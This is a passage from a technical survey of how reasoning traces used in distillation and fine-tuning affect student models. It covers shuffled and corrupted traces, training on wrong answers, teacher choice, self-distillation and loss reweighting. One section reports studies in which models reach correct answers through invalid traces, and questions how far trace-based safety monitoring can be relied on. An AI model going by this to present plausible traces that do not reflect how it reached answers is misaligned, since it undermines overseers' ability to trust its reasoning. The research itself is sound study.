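The last three changes, deleting, replacing and shuffling steps, affect how the steps fit together. Another model split each trace into steps at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction. Li and colleagues then altered the steps but not the final write-up of the solution. Deleting steps shortens the traces, so the student learns to write less, and that alone could lower its score. Replacing steps with ones from other correct traces keeps the length roughly constant, but it can put combinatorics in the middle of a geometry problem. Shuffling keeps the length and the subject and changes only the order, yet it still removed about 10 of the 12 points. More than 92% of the responses from the student trained on shuffled traces opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

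Randomising every digit did more harm than any other change, even though it leaves the structure intact. This counts against Li and colleagues' conclusion that structure matters and content doesn't. A short calculation suggests why the damage is so sudden. If each digit has probability $p$ of being replaced by a random one, the original digit appears with probability $1 - 0.9p$ and each of the other nine with probability $0.1p$. At $p = 0.7$ these probabilities are 0.37 and 0.07, so the right digit is still about five times as likely as any other, and a student that learns these probabilities can still favour correct numbers. At $p = 1$ every digit has probability 0.1, so the student has no basis for favouring the correct one.

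A model that writes random digits in its trace can't use the trace to store intermediate results, which seems to be a large part of a trace's purpose. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces had little effect on performance in tasks such as long multiplication. So a better summary of Li and colleagues' results may be that each part of a trace has to depend on the problem and on the earlier parts. An occasional wrong sum leaves most of that dependence in place, but shuffled steps and fully random digits don't.

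### Training only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger test of training on wrong answers. They had Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each. They then trained separate students on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 wrong ones. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

| Student | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on wrong answers |
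|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these runs and a second set with a different loss, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the others. They kept 94.7% of the gain from training, a more informative figure because it excludes what the students could already do. Llama did worst with the standard loss, keeping 79% of its gain.

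The result also held outside maths. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.4 before training, 37.3 after training on correct maths solutions and 38.9 after training on wrong ones. Turning on the teacher's thinking mode makes the traces several times longer. The same student then averaged 46.5 on maths after training on correct traces and 44.4 after training on wrong ones, so the wrong traces produced about 92% of the gain from correct ones.

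Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are close to correct, so the finding doesn't cover traces whose reasoning is mostly wrong. In one trace they print, the task is to multiply a long chain of fractions in which each numerator cancels the next denominator. The solution cancels correctly but starts the chain one term too late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. Nearly every line is still a good example of how to solve the problem.

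Adding wrong solutions helped less as the number of correct ones grew. With only 512 correct solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4, and adding 2,560 wrong ones raised this to 26.4. The mixed set was six times as large, and the number of passes through the data was the same, so part of the improvement may come from more training.

### Problems the student could already solve

Yu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the behavioural hypothesis. On this view, a student mainly learns a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and completing a long derivation, and applies it to knowledge it already has.

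They tested this in two ways. First, they gave the students the training problems again. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on those problems rose by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 after training on correct ones. A student that had memorised its data would have repeated the wrong answers it had seen.

The other test used only problems that the student could already solve. Yu and colleagues had each base model attempt about 17,000 problems eight times and kept those it got right at least seven times. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They then collected enough teacher solutions to these problems to match the size of the earlier training sets. Students trained on these solutions improved about as much on the maths tests as students trained on 3,000 random problems, so learning the answers to new problems can't account for the improvement.

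Another of the paper's measurements supports the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its average accuracy per attempt was only 19.1%. Training on correct solutions more than doubled the average, to 42.8%, while the share solved at least once rose only to 69.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already sometimes solve.

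The student may still gain some knowledge in these experiments. A solution to an easy problem can contain a method that helps with a harder one, and Yu and colleagues say only that their test reduces the role of new knowledge. The experiments also don't show which behaviour matters. Some of the improvement could come simply from finishing with an answer in the expected form. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2 on GPQA, well below the 25 that guessing would give, so it probably often failed to produce a usable answer. After training on correct maths solutions, it scored 29.6, and much of that rise may reflect the form of its answers rather than better reasoning.

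### Four training sets compared

If traces teach a way of working, traces from a very narrow task should help with much broader ones. Ren and colleagues tested this, along with two other questions about the data, by training on four sets of about 20,000 examples with the same eight-epoch schedule. The first was their usual set of long maths traces. The second kept the same problems and final write-ups but removed the traces. The third paired the same problems with short human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of uneven quality. The fourth had long traces for Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target.

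| Student and training data | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B-Base** | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long maths traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Write-ups only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| **InternLM2.5-20B** | 53.7 | 1.7 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 51.1 |
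| Long maths traces | 80.3 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| Write-ups only | 57.9 | 5.0 | 17.9 | 35.7 | 52.6 |
| NuminaMath | 45.7 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 29.3 | 39.1 |
| Countdown traces | 54.5 | 2.3 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 39.6 |

Without the trace, the Qwen student lost most of its gain on the reasoning tests, though it followed instructions slightly better. More surprisingly, training on traces from Countdown, a game with no algebra or geometry, raised the AIME24 score from 14.7 to 41.7, while training on write-ups of real maths problems raised it only to 17.0. Countdown traces contain many failed attempts that are checked and then replaced with something else, and this seems to be useful well beyond the game.

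Training on Countdown barely improved InternLM2.5-20B's maths. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model knew too little mathematics for a better search procedure to help. Its programming score rose by 4.5 points, but its GPQA score of 25.3 is about what guessing would produce. Training on Countdown also lowered IFEval scores for both students in the table and for Qwen3-8B-Base, so Countdown is a poor choice for a developer who cares about instruction following.

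### Why poor solutions do more harm than wrong answers

Training on NuminaMath lowered scores broadly. Qwen3-14B-Base lost nearly half its programming score, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 29.1 to 7.9 on the same test, with little or no recovery as training went on. Li and colleagues found similar harm from short solutions in a related collection, NuminaMath-CoT, which lowered their student's average from 54.2 to 43.8. Wrong answers do little harm, so it seems odd that solutions to real problems, many of them presumably correct, do so much.

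In Yu and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.2 after training on wrong-answer traces, but only 22.8 after training on NuminaMath-CoT with the same loss. The problems and the number of epochs differed, so the size of the gap is approximate.

The likely explanation is that we learn little about how useful a solution is to imitate from checking its final answer. A competent model that gets a problem wrong usually still writes out its steps, and most follow from the ones before. A short solution may reach the right answer while leaving out steps that a human reader can fill in. Training on it teaches the student to jump to a result without working through the steps that support it. Some short solutions are also bad. One that Li and colleagues print derives two incompatible conditions on a number, ignores one and answers 100, when the right answer is 901.

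Length can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues' write-ups were also short but didn't cause the same damage. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, but the write-ups also came from a different source, a language model whose style may be easier for a student to learn. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that students often learned more from model-written traces with wrong answers than from correct human-written ones. They give two reasons: the model's text is closer to what the student would write anyway, and wrong traces often contain correct steps. Both probably contribute here, but Ren and colleagues' comparison can't separate them.

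Checking the final answer is therefore a useful way for developers to filter traces, but a weak measure of their quality. Developers have little reason to train on wrong traces when correct ones are plentiful, but when correct ones are scarce, complete attempts that narrowly fail are likely to be more useful for training than terse solutions that reach the right answer.

### Which parts of a correct trace to cut

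A trace can also continue needlessly after reaching the right answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, used a language model to find the point in each trace where the answer already had enough support and delete the reasoning after it. The editing model could not rewrite any text, and the final answer stayed in place. They trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct on 4,780 traces from each of two teachers. Editing the traces raised the trained model's average score on three maths tests from 36.3 to 45.7 with one teacher and from 41.1 to 49.8 with the other.

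In a separate check, a model estimated the probability of the correct answer after each sentence of the traces. The probability generally rose up to the cut and fell in the deleted part, so the extra text seems to have reversed some of that rise. Shorter traces alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers cut a similar amount from the end of each trace without regard to where the reasoning had concluded, the student averaged 29.0, compared with 41.1 from uncut traces. But a random cut can also remove necessary steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of redundant text from elsewhere in the trace.

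A stronger student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, benefited much less. It gained about two points on average, mostly from solving two or three more problems on a 40-problem test. Editing the traces shortened the weaker student's responses by 45% with one teacher and 61% with the other, so part of its gain may come from finishing its answers.

Removing mistakes from a reasoning trace is riskier than removing repetition. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) grouped the approaches tried in each trace and removed near-duplicates, keeping at least one from each group. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's AIME24 score from 46.7 to 53.3 and hardly changed its MATH500 score. When they also removed approaches that led to wrong conclusions, AIME24 fell to 40.0 and MATH500 fell from 91.4 to 88.2. Three of the four combinations of student and teacher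 showed a similar decline, the exception being Llama-3.1-8B, which improved on two of the three tests. Luo and colleagues point out that many of the deleted mistakes were later corrected in the trace, so the student lost examples of noticing an error and recovering from it.

### Whether a trace explains the answer

If a student can learn from false working, the meaning of a trace may matter less than it appears to. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested an extreme case with mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, so that pretraining could not affect the result. Each example had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm that gives each square a score

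$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the distance from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. A* repeatedly explores from the square with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. For a second training set, the researchers swapped the traces, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze, followed by the right path for the original one.

A model trained on paths alone found a valid path in 10.0% of new mazes of the training type. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On another type of maze, the gap between correct and swapped traces was much larger, at 56.2% versus 89.1%. The swapped-trace models never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given.

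This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' results. Among their structural tests, the student did worst when its traces contained steps from other problems. Consistency may explain part of the difference. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. A student that always sees a whole, orderly trace from another maze can learn that the trace's details are irrelevant to the path. Li and colleagues' inserted steps came from many problems and didn't form a coherent whole. Their student also started with considerable mathematical ability that bad training could damage, whereas the maze models started with none.

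Irrelevant traces don't help on every task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), who include two of the maze researchers, trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. A program can identify which quantities each answer depends on and check every step. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

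| Training trace | All problems up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Trace from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

Here a trace from another problem was worse than no trace, and on longer problems it was barely better than answering zero. Relevance clearly matters for this task, but readability matters much less. The scrambled traces opened with a jumble of the right words and numbers, and the model learned to write similar ones. No trace it wrote passed the checker, yet a lightly scrambled trace helped as much as a correct one. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry information from one step of the model's computation to the next, from reasoning text,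 which is what a person takes the same tokens to mean in English. A jumble can carry that information even if it makes no sense to a person.

Even models trained only on correct traces can reach a right answer through a faulty trace. In Puduppully and colleagues' tests, the trace was faulty for 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily help. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained one of their maze models further with RL, its accuracy on one type of maze rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of its valid paths that came with a valid trace fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

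Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that relying on traces for safety monitoring is unwise and that independent checks of the answer are better. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Most of these models were tiny and had no pretraining in ordinary language, although the researchers report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning, and neither study measured whether traces reflect the computation behind the answer. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect.

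The results show that a plausible trace and a correct answer are weak evidence of how the model reached the answer, especially on problems harder than those in its training data. Reading a sample of traces may not reveal invalid reasoning. On the 23-operation problems, about half of the invalid traces with correct answers had no error of form or arithmetic. They used the wrong quantities, which could be detected only by comparing the trace with the original problem.

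## Choosing who writes the traces

A stronger model usually writes the reasoning traces. The student model can also write its own training text with the help of worked examples, and a third model can rewrite the stronger model's reasoning in the student's style, or the reverse. The choice affects how well the student does on new problems and how much of its earlier ability it keeps.

### Two strong teachers

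Correct traces from two strong models can differ a good deal in their value as training data. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected verified traces from two open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the same set of about 500,000 maths problems. They trained four student models on each set of traces, and the students had these average scores on five maths tests.

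| Student | Trained on R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Every student did better when trained on gpt-oss traces than on R1 traces, even though the R1 traces were easier to predict. Training loss settled at 0.2–0.3 on the R1 traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. Longer training didn't close the performance gap for the two students tested, and neither did raising the response limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for three students. All five tests are maths, so the result covers new and often harder problems but not new subjects.

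Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the gap to branching. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label each step of the traces. About 33% of R1's steps proposed a new idea or route and 62% developed the current one, compared with 23% and 75% for gpt-oss. R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The students learned these patterns, and the one trained on R1's traces sometimes proposed ideas that it had already abandoned.

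To test the explanation, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps in every trace and retrained two of the students. Scores fell more with the gpt-oss traces than with R1's, where they barely changed and rose on a few tests. This fits the idea that many of R1's steps don't help reach the answer, though it doesn't show that those steps are the branches.

In a more direct experiment, the researchers filtered the R1 traces by how much they branched, measured as the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Dropping the 10% that branched most raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 54.9 to 58.5 at the longer response limit. Training on only the least branching half raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4 to 59.6, while training on the most branching half lowered it to 56.2. Removing the longest 20% of traces instead lowered the students' scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

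Branching probably explains only part of Qwen3-8B's gap, because the best filtered set closed about 40% of it. Trying alternatives can't be harmful in itself, since traces from the Countdown game are full of failed attempts and still improved a student's maths. The difference may be that R1 often drops an idea before working it out, whereas Countdown traces contain each attempt in full.

### Text that is close to the student's own

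A popular rule for choosing traces is to prefer text to which the student model already assigns high probability. *Shape of Thought* provides some of the best evidence for this rule. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase human-written maths solutions without adding detail, then trained smaller Gemma models on the results. The scores below are for 500 competition problems.

| Training data | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
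|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | 30 |
| Paraphrased human solutions | 20 | 37 |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23 | 34 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19 | 32 |

Paraphrasing also helped with programming. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 28% of test problems after training on human solutions and 46% after training on paraphrases, close to the 47% it solved after training on the teacher's own correct solutions. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, so they are all somewhat inflated. The smallest Gemma model gained three points, which could be chance.

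It's less clear that closeness explains the gains. Paraphrasing the maths solutions lowered their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, only from 4.00 to 3.87. That is a small change to produce a seven-point gain, so the paraphrases may also have spelled out steps that the human writers left implicit. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity and training loss are indirect measures of closeness, and they tested no student above 9 billion parameters.

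This seems to conflict with the comparison of R1 and gpt-oss, where training on the text with the lower loss worked less well. But a trace can have a low average loss either because its phrasing is familiar or because it contains a lot of routine text. Li, Xi and colleagues found that most of the loss came from a minority of tokens, such as "thus" and "perhaps", at points where the reasoning changes direction. After training, representative tokens of this kind had similar average losses in the two datasets (1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss), but R1's text had more easy tokens around them. If, for example, the tokens at turning points had a loss of 1.6 and routine tokens 0.05, a trace with 10% turning-point tokens would average about 0.2, and one with 35% would average about 0.6.

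*Shape of Thought* also found low loss alongside poor results. The researchers asked the teacher for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The small Gemma's starting loss was 0.59 on these, 0.57 on good model-written solutions and 0.86 on human ones. It scored 8% after training on the flawed solutions and 23% after training on the good ones. Although a high starting loss can indicate that a text is unfamiliar to the student, a low one doesn't show that the text is worth learning, so starting loss is a poor way to choose between two fluent teachers.

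### Why outside text displaces earlier behaviour

How closely the teacher's writing resembles the student's also affects forgetting. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so when SFT makes the teacher's token more likely, it makes others less likely. If the teacher writes differently from the student, the tokens that lose probability are mostly the ones the student used to write. The student uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the change can spread to tasks outside the training data. Text the student wrote itself consists mostly of tokens it already gives high probability, so learning from it usually requires smaller changes.

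KL divergence measures the difference between the two models more exactly, and its value depends on which model's probabilities are used as weights. Forward KL weights each possible output by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student rarely produces outputs that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL uses the student's probability, so it is large when the student often produces outputs that the teacher rarely produces. SFT on text sampled from the teacher minimises forward KL, up to a constant.

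Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half, while the student uses A 99% of the time and B 1%. The two divergences are

$$D_{\text{forward}} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

If the student never used B, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would be only 0.69. So forward KL pushes the student strongly towards using B, while reverse KL penalises a student that uses only A fairly lightly, because the teacher uses A too.

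Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, prove a version of this for a simplified model of reasoning. They treat a solution as a path through a graph, with a few essential steps and many trivial ones. Training on complete paths changes the model's preferences at every step of each path, including trivial steps where an earlier task needed a different choice. Training on the model's own paths, with hints about the essential steps only, changes preferences only at those steps. The model can learn a single task either way, but training on complete paths can overwrite what it learned for earlier tasks. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that related tasks conflict only at trivial steps and that the hints never affect those steps. The model must also have learned varied enough paths in pretraining to reach the essential steps by itself.

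The size of a model's shift is only a rough guide to the damage, since some of the largest shifts Huan and colleagues measured came with better scores.

### Self-distillation

RL keeps the text on-policy but needs a way to score attempts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only demonstrations (example answers from an expert). The same model serves as both student and teacher.

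1. The student reads a question and writes a response without seeing the demonstration.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, reads the question, the demonstration and a request to answer in its own way. It doesn't write anything. It goes through the student's response and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
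4. The teacher's parameters follow the student's as a moving average, and the cycle repeats with another question.

The method depends on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On a task that involves choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of cases unaided and all of them with the demonstration. The perfect score is less impressive because the demonstration contains the answer. A more useful finding is that the teacher stays fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence from it of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a student trained on the demonstrations by SFT.

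The derivation uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked better in practice. The student still wrote the text, so who writes it may matter more than the direction of the divergence. In another experiment that supports this, training the student on responses written by the same teacher worked better on the tool task than plain SFT but worse than the full method.

Self-distillation also helped the model use new facts. The researchers trained it on questions about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining data ended. On questions that relied on those facts without asking for them directly, the SFT student scored 80% and the self-distilled student scored 98%. On three other tasks, including the tool task, self-distillation improved the new skill with little loss on general tests, while SFT lowered scores on those tests substantially.

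Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. On science questions it beat SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it did worse than SFT at 3 billion, where the model learned too little from examples in its prompt. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text. The researchers also found it difficult to turn a model that doesn't write out its reasoning into one that does, so self-distillation can't easily replace a strong teacher for that purpose.

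### Tuning a reasoning model on data without traces

Many datasets contain answers but no reasoning, which is a particular problem for a model that already reasons at length. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one such model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning. With plain SFT, the model learned from these examples to write less. Its average response fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on the medical test fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens.

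Measuring accuracy doesn't always reveal that a model has stopped writing reasoning traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with short explanations but no traces. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing complete, non-empty traces altogether, while their accuracy kept improving and reached 50–57%.

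The habit spread to other subjects. On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace only 60% of the time after this training and got 80% of the answers right. When it did write a valid trace, 98% of its answers were right. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still reason well but did so less often. That's plausible, but the model may also have written valid traces mostly on easier problems, which would raise the 98%.

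Whether training examples included an empty trace before the answer or left out the trace markers entirely had a large effect on how much reasoning the models kept. Llama-R1-8B stopped writing traces for chemistry questions when trained without the markers, but still wrote them 71% of the time when trained with empty traces. Qwen3-8B kept more of its reasoning on school maths when trained without the markers. In both cases, the format that preserved more reasoning was not the model's default.

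The simplest remedy is to include the empty trace but mask it from the loss, so the student isn't trained to write one. This preserved much of the reasoning in three of the four models. Alternatively, a teacher model can write the missing traces. With traces from GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B reached 55% on chemistry, compared with 44–47% with masking. But teacher-written traces failed with Olmo-3-7B, which produced valid traces for only 22% of the school maths problems after training on them, compared with 69% with masking. Most of its invalid traces were incomplete.

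### Rewriting in the student's manner

Traces can also be made by improving the student's own attempts. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REDIST, for questions that require combining facts from several passages.

The student makes four attempts at each question, and a frozen copy of the student picks the most useful one. A second model then rewrites that attempt. If the attempt was right, the rewriter removes unsupported claims and makes the links between facts explicit. If it was wrong, the rewriter also sees the right answer and repairs the reasoning. The frozen copy then reads each version along with the question and passages. It keeps the versions from which it can recover the right answer, and the student trains on the one that makes that answer most probable.

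Qwen3-8B trained on one dataset, MuSiQue, and the researchers also tested it on two others. The scores are percentages of answers that matched exactly.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Student's traces, chosen by the frozen copy | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
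| Rewrites made without the student's attempt | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Full REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

On MuSiQue, training on bare answers does nearly as well as the full method, and showing the rewriter the student's attempt adds only three points. On 2Wiki, both differences are about 20 points. The attempt evidently gives the rewriter something that the question, passages and answer don't, though showing it had a much smaller effect on HotpotQA. These tasks are closely related, and on a more distant one, multiple-choice questions about long documents, the full method raised accuracy only from 62.3% to 64.0%.

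When the researchers replaced Qwen3-14B with Gemma4-26B-A4B as the rewriter, the student's 2Wiki score fell to 62.4, although the share of failed attempts that the rewriter repaired hardly changed. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the student, which may have helped, but the two rewriters also differ in other ways.

Some companies sell access to a strong model but hide its traces, so a developer gets only the answers. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) generates reasoning to go with such answers. The generator is a Qwen model trained on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max to reconstruct the reasoning from the rest of the conversation, including the answer. A critic model learns to tell real Qwen reasoning from generated reasoning, and the generator trains against it. The critic also picks the best of four candidate traces.

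The main test used 5,000 examples of coding work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for which the original traces were available. A Qwen3.5-9B student trained on Fable 5's reasoning and answers scored 64.6 on HumanEval+ and 52.4 on MBPP+, two programming benchmarks. When trained on the same answers with generated Qwen-style reasoning instead, it scored 68.3 and 59.5.

Wang suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had only one training run, and the HumanEval+ gain amounts to six problems. The score of the student trained on the original traces also varied widely during training, from 66.5 at step 600 to 33.5 at step 1,200 and 64.6 at the end. At step 600 it was ten points ahead of the other student. A familiar style can't be sufficient, because a student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers scored only 47.0 and 24.6. Wang is also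 a researcher working alone who advertises a service that sells these traces, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The generator receives the answer before it writes the reasoning, so the trace is a plausible explanation of the answer rather than a record of how Fable 5 reached it. The student still trains on the stronger model's answers, so a developer has to check whether the provider's terms allow that.

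### Changing the loss instead of the text

A developer who can't get better text can change how strongly the student learns from each token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the SFT gradient as if it came from RL. For a prompt $x$ with demonstration $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

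where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student writes response $y$. In this form the student writes its own responses and gets a reward of 1 only when it happens to reproduce the demonstration exactly. The factor $1/\pi_\theta$ then multiplies that reward, so the less likely the demonstration, the larger the multiplier. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for much of SFT's poor generalisation.

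To fix this, they multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability $p$, treating that multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the same gradient as replacing the loss $-\log p$ with $-p$.

The standard loss pushes up the correct token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, with strength $1-p$. The new loss does so with strength $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the strengths are 0.5 and 0.25, and at $p = 0.01$ they are 0.99 and about 0.01. The main effect of the new loss is therefore that the student nearly ignores tokens it finds very unlikely. Wu and colleagues describe the standard loss's gradients as excessively large, which is a little misleading because its push on the raw score never exceeds 1.

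This helps when those tokens aren't worth learning. Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, whose short solutions made student models worse in earlier experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 on five maths tests before training, 18.0 after standard SFT and 31.6 with the new loss. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 21.3, 23.6 and 37.2.

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on short NuminaMath-CoT solutions, medium-length solutions from Qwen3-4B, and long traces from the same teacher in thinking mode. Each pair of scores below lists the result for the standard loss first and the $-p$ loss second.

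| Student | Short (426 tokens on average) | Medium (1,337) | Long (9,062) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8, 37.4 | 42.8, 44.1 | 45.6, 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3, 43.0 | 47.5, 48.4 | 56.1, 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9, 33.9 | 39.2, 39.6 | 46.4, 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3, 21.8 | 29.2, 29.6 | 30.3, 23.3 |

The new loss helped every student trained on short solutions and hurt every student trained on long traces, leaving Qwen2.5-7B below its untrained score of 20.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, while many of those in long traces mark where the reasoning changes direction or stops. This matches the finding that the hardest tokens in R1 and gpt-oss traces were words at such turning points. After training on long traces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 29,000 tokens per response with the new loss, against 14,000 with the standard loss. But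 Qwen3-4B-Base wrote half as many tokens with the new loss and still lost five points, so a failure to stop doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

The short solutions also came from a different source, so length may not determine which loss works better. The researchers used the same learning rate for both losses, although $-p$ gives smaller gradients, and a higher rate might have helped it on long traces. Every student got its best score from long traces with the standard loss, so the new loss is mainly useful for poor data that a developer can't replace. The new loss still caused some forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, less than standard SFT but more than self-distillation.

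### Which writer to choose

None of these studies compares a strong teacher, self-distillation and rewriting on the same student and problems, so any rule for choosing between them has to combine results from separate studies. It is best to start by checking whether the student already reasons at length.

If it doesn't, a developer should use verified traces from a strong model with the standard loss. Neither the teachers' benchmark ranking nor the student's training loss is enough to choose between teachers. It is safer to have two or three candidates solve the same few thousand problems, train a pilot student on each set and compare the students on the target tasks. If the best available traces often jump between unfinished ideas, it is worth dropping the 10% that do so most, rather than the longest ones, and testing again.

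Self-distillation is the better first choice when the student already reasons well and needs a new skill, provided the student has about 7 billion parameters or more and the extra training time is acceptable. A quick test is whether the student produces sound reasoning of its own when given a demonstration in the prompt. If it can't, its traces won't be useful for training it. Rewriting the student's attempts is a reasonable alternative when a capable rewriter and verified answers are available, although the good evidence so far is limited to questions about supplied passages.

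When the data contains only answers and neither method is practical, the developer should mask the empty trace and track how often the student still writes a complete trace. The $-p$ loss is worth trying on short solutions of uneven quality, but not on long traces.

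## Training on critiques to improve problem solving

Nearly all the students described so far trained on solutions. A teacher can also write critiques of solutions, and a student trained only on these critiques sometimes gets better at solving problems. Later experiments confirm that this can happen, but it is less clear whether critiques work better than good solutions, or why they work.

### How Critique Fine-Tuning works

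Wang and colleagues call their method Critique Fine-Tuning (CFT). As in the earlier carpet example, the student reads a question and an unchecked, or noisy, answer and learns to write GPT-4o's critique. The critique briefly explains whether the answer is correct and ends with "right" or "wrong". At test time, the student solves new questions directly, without a critique.

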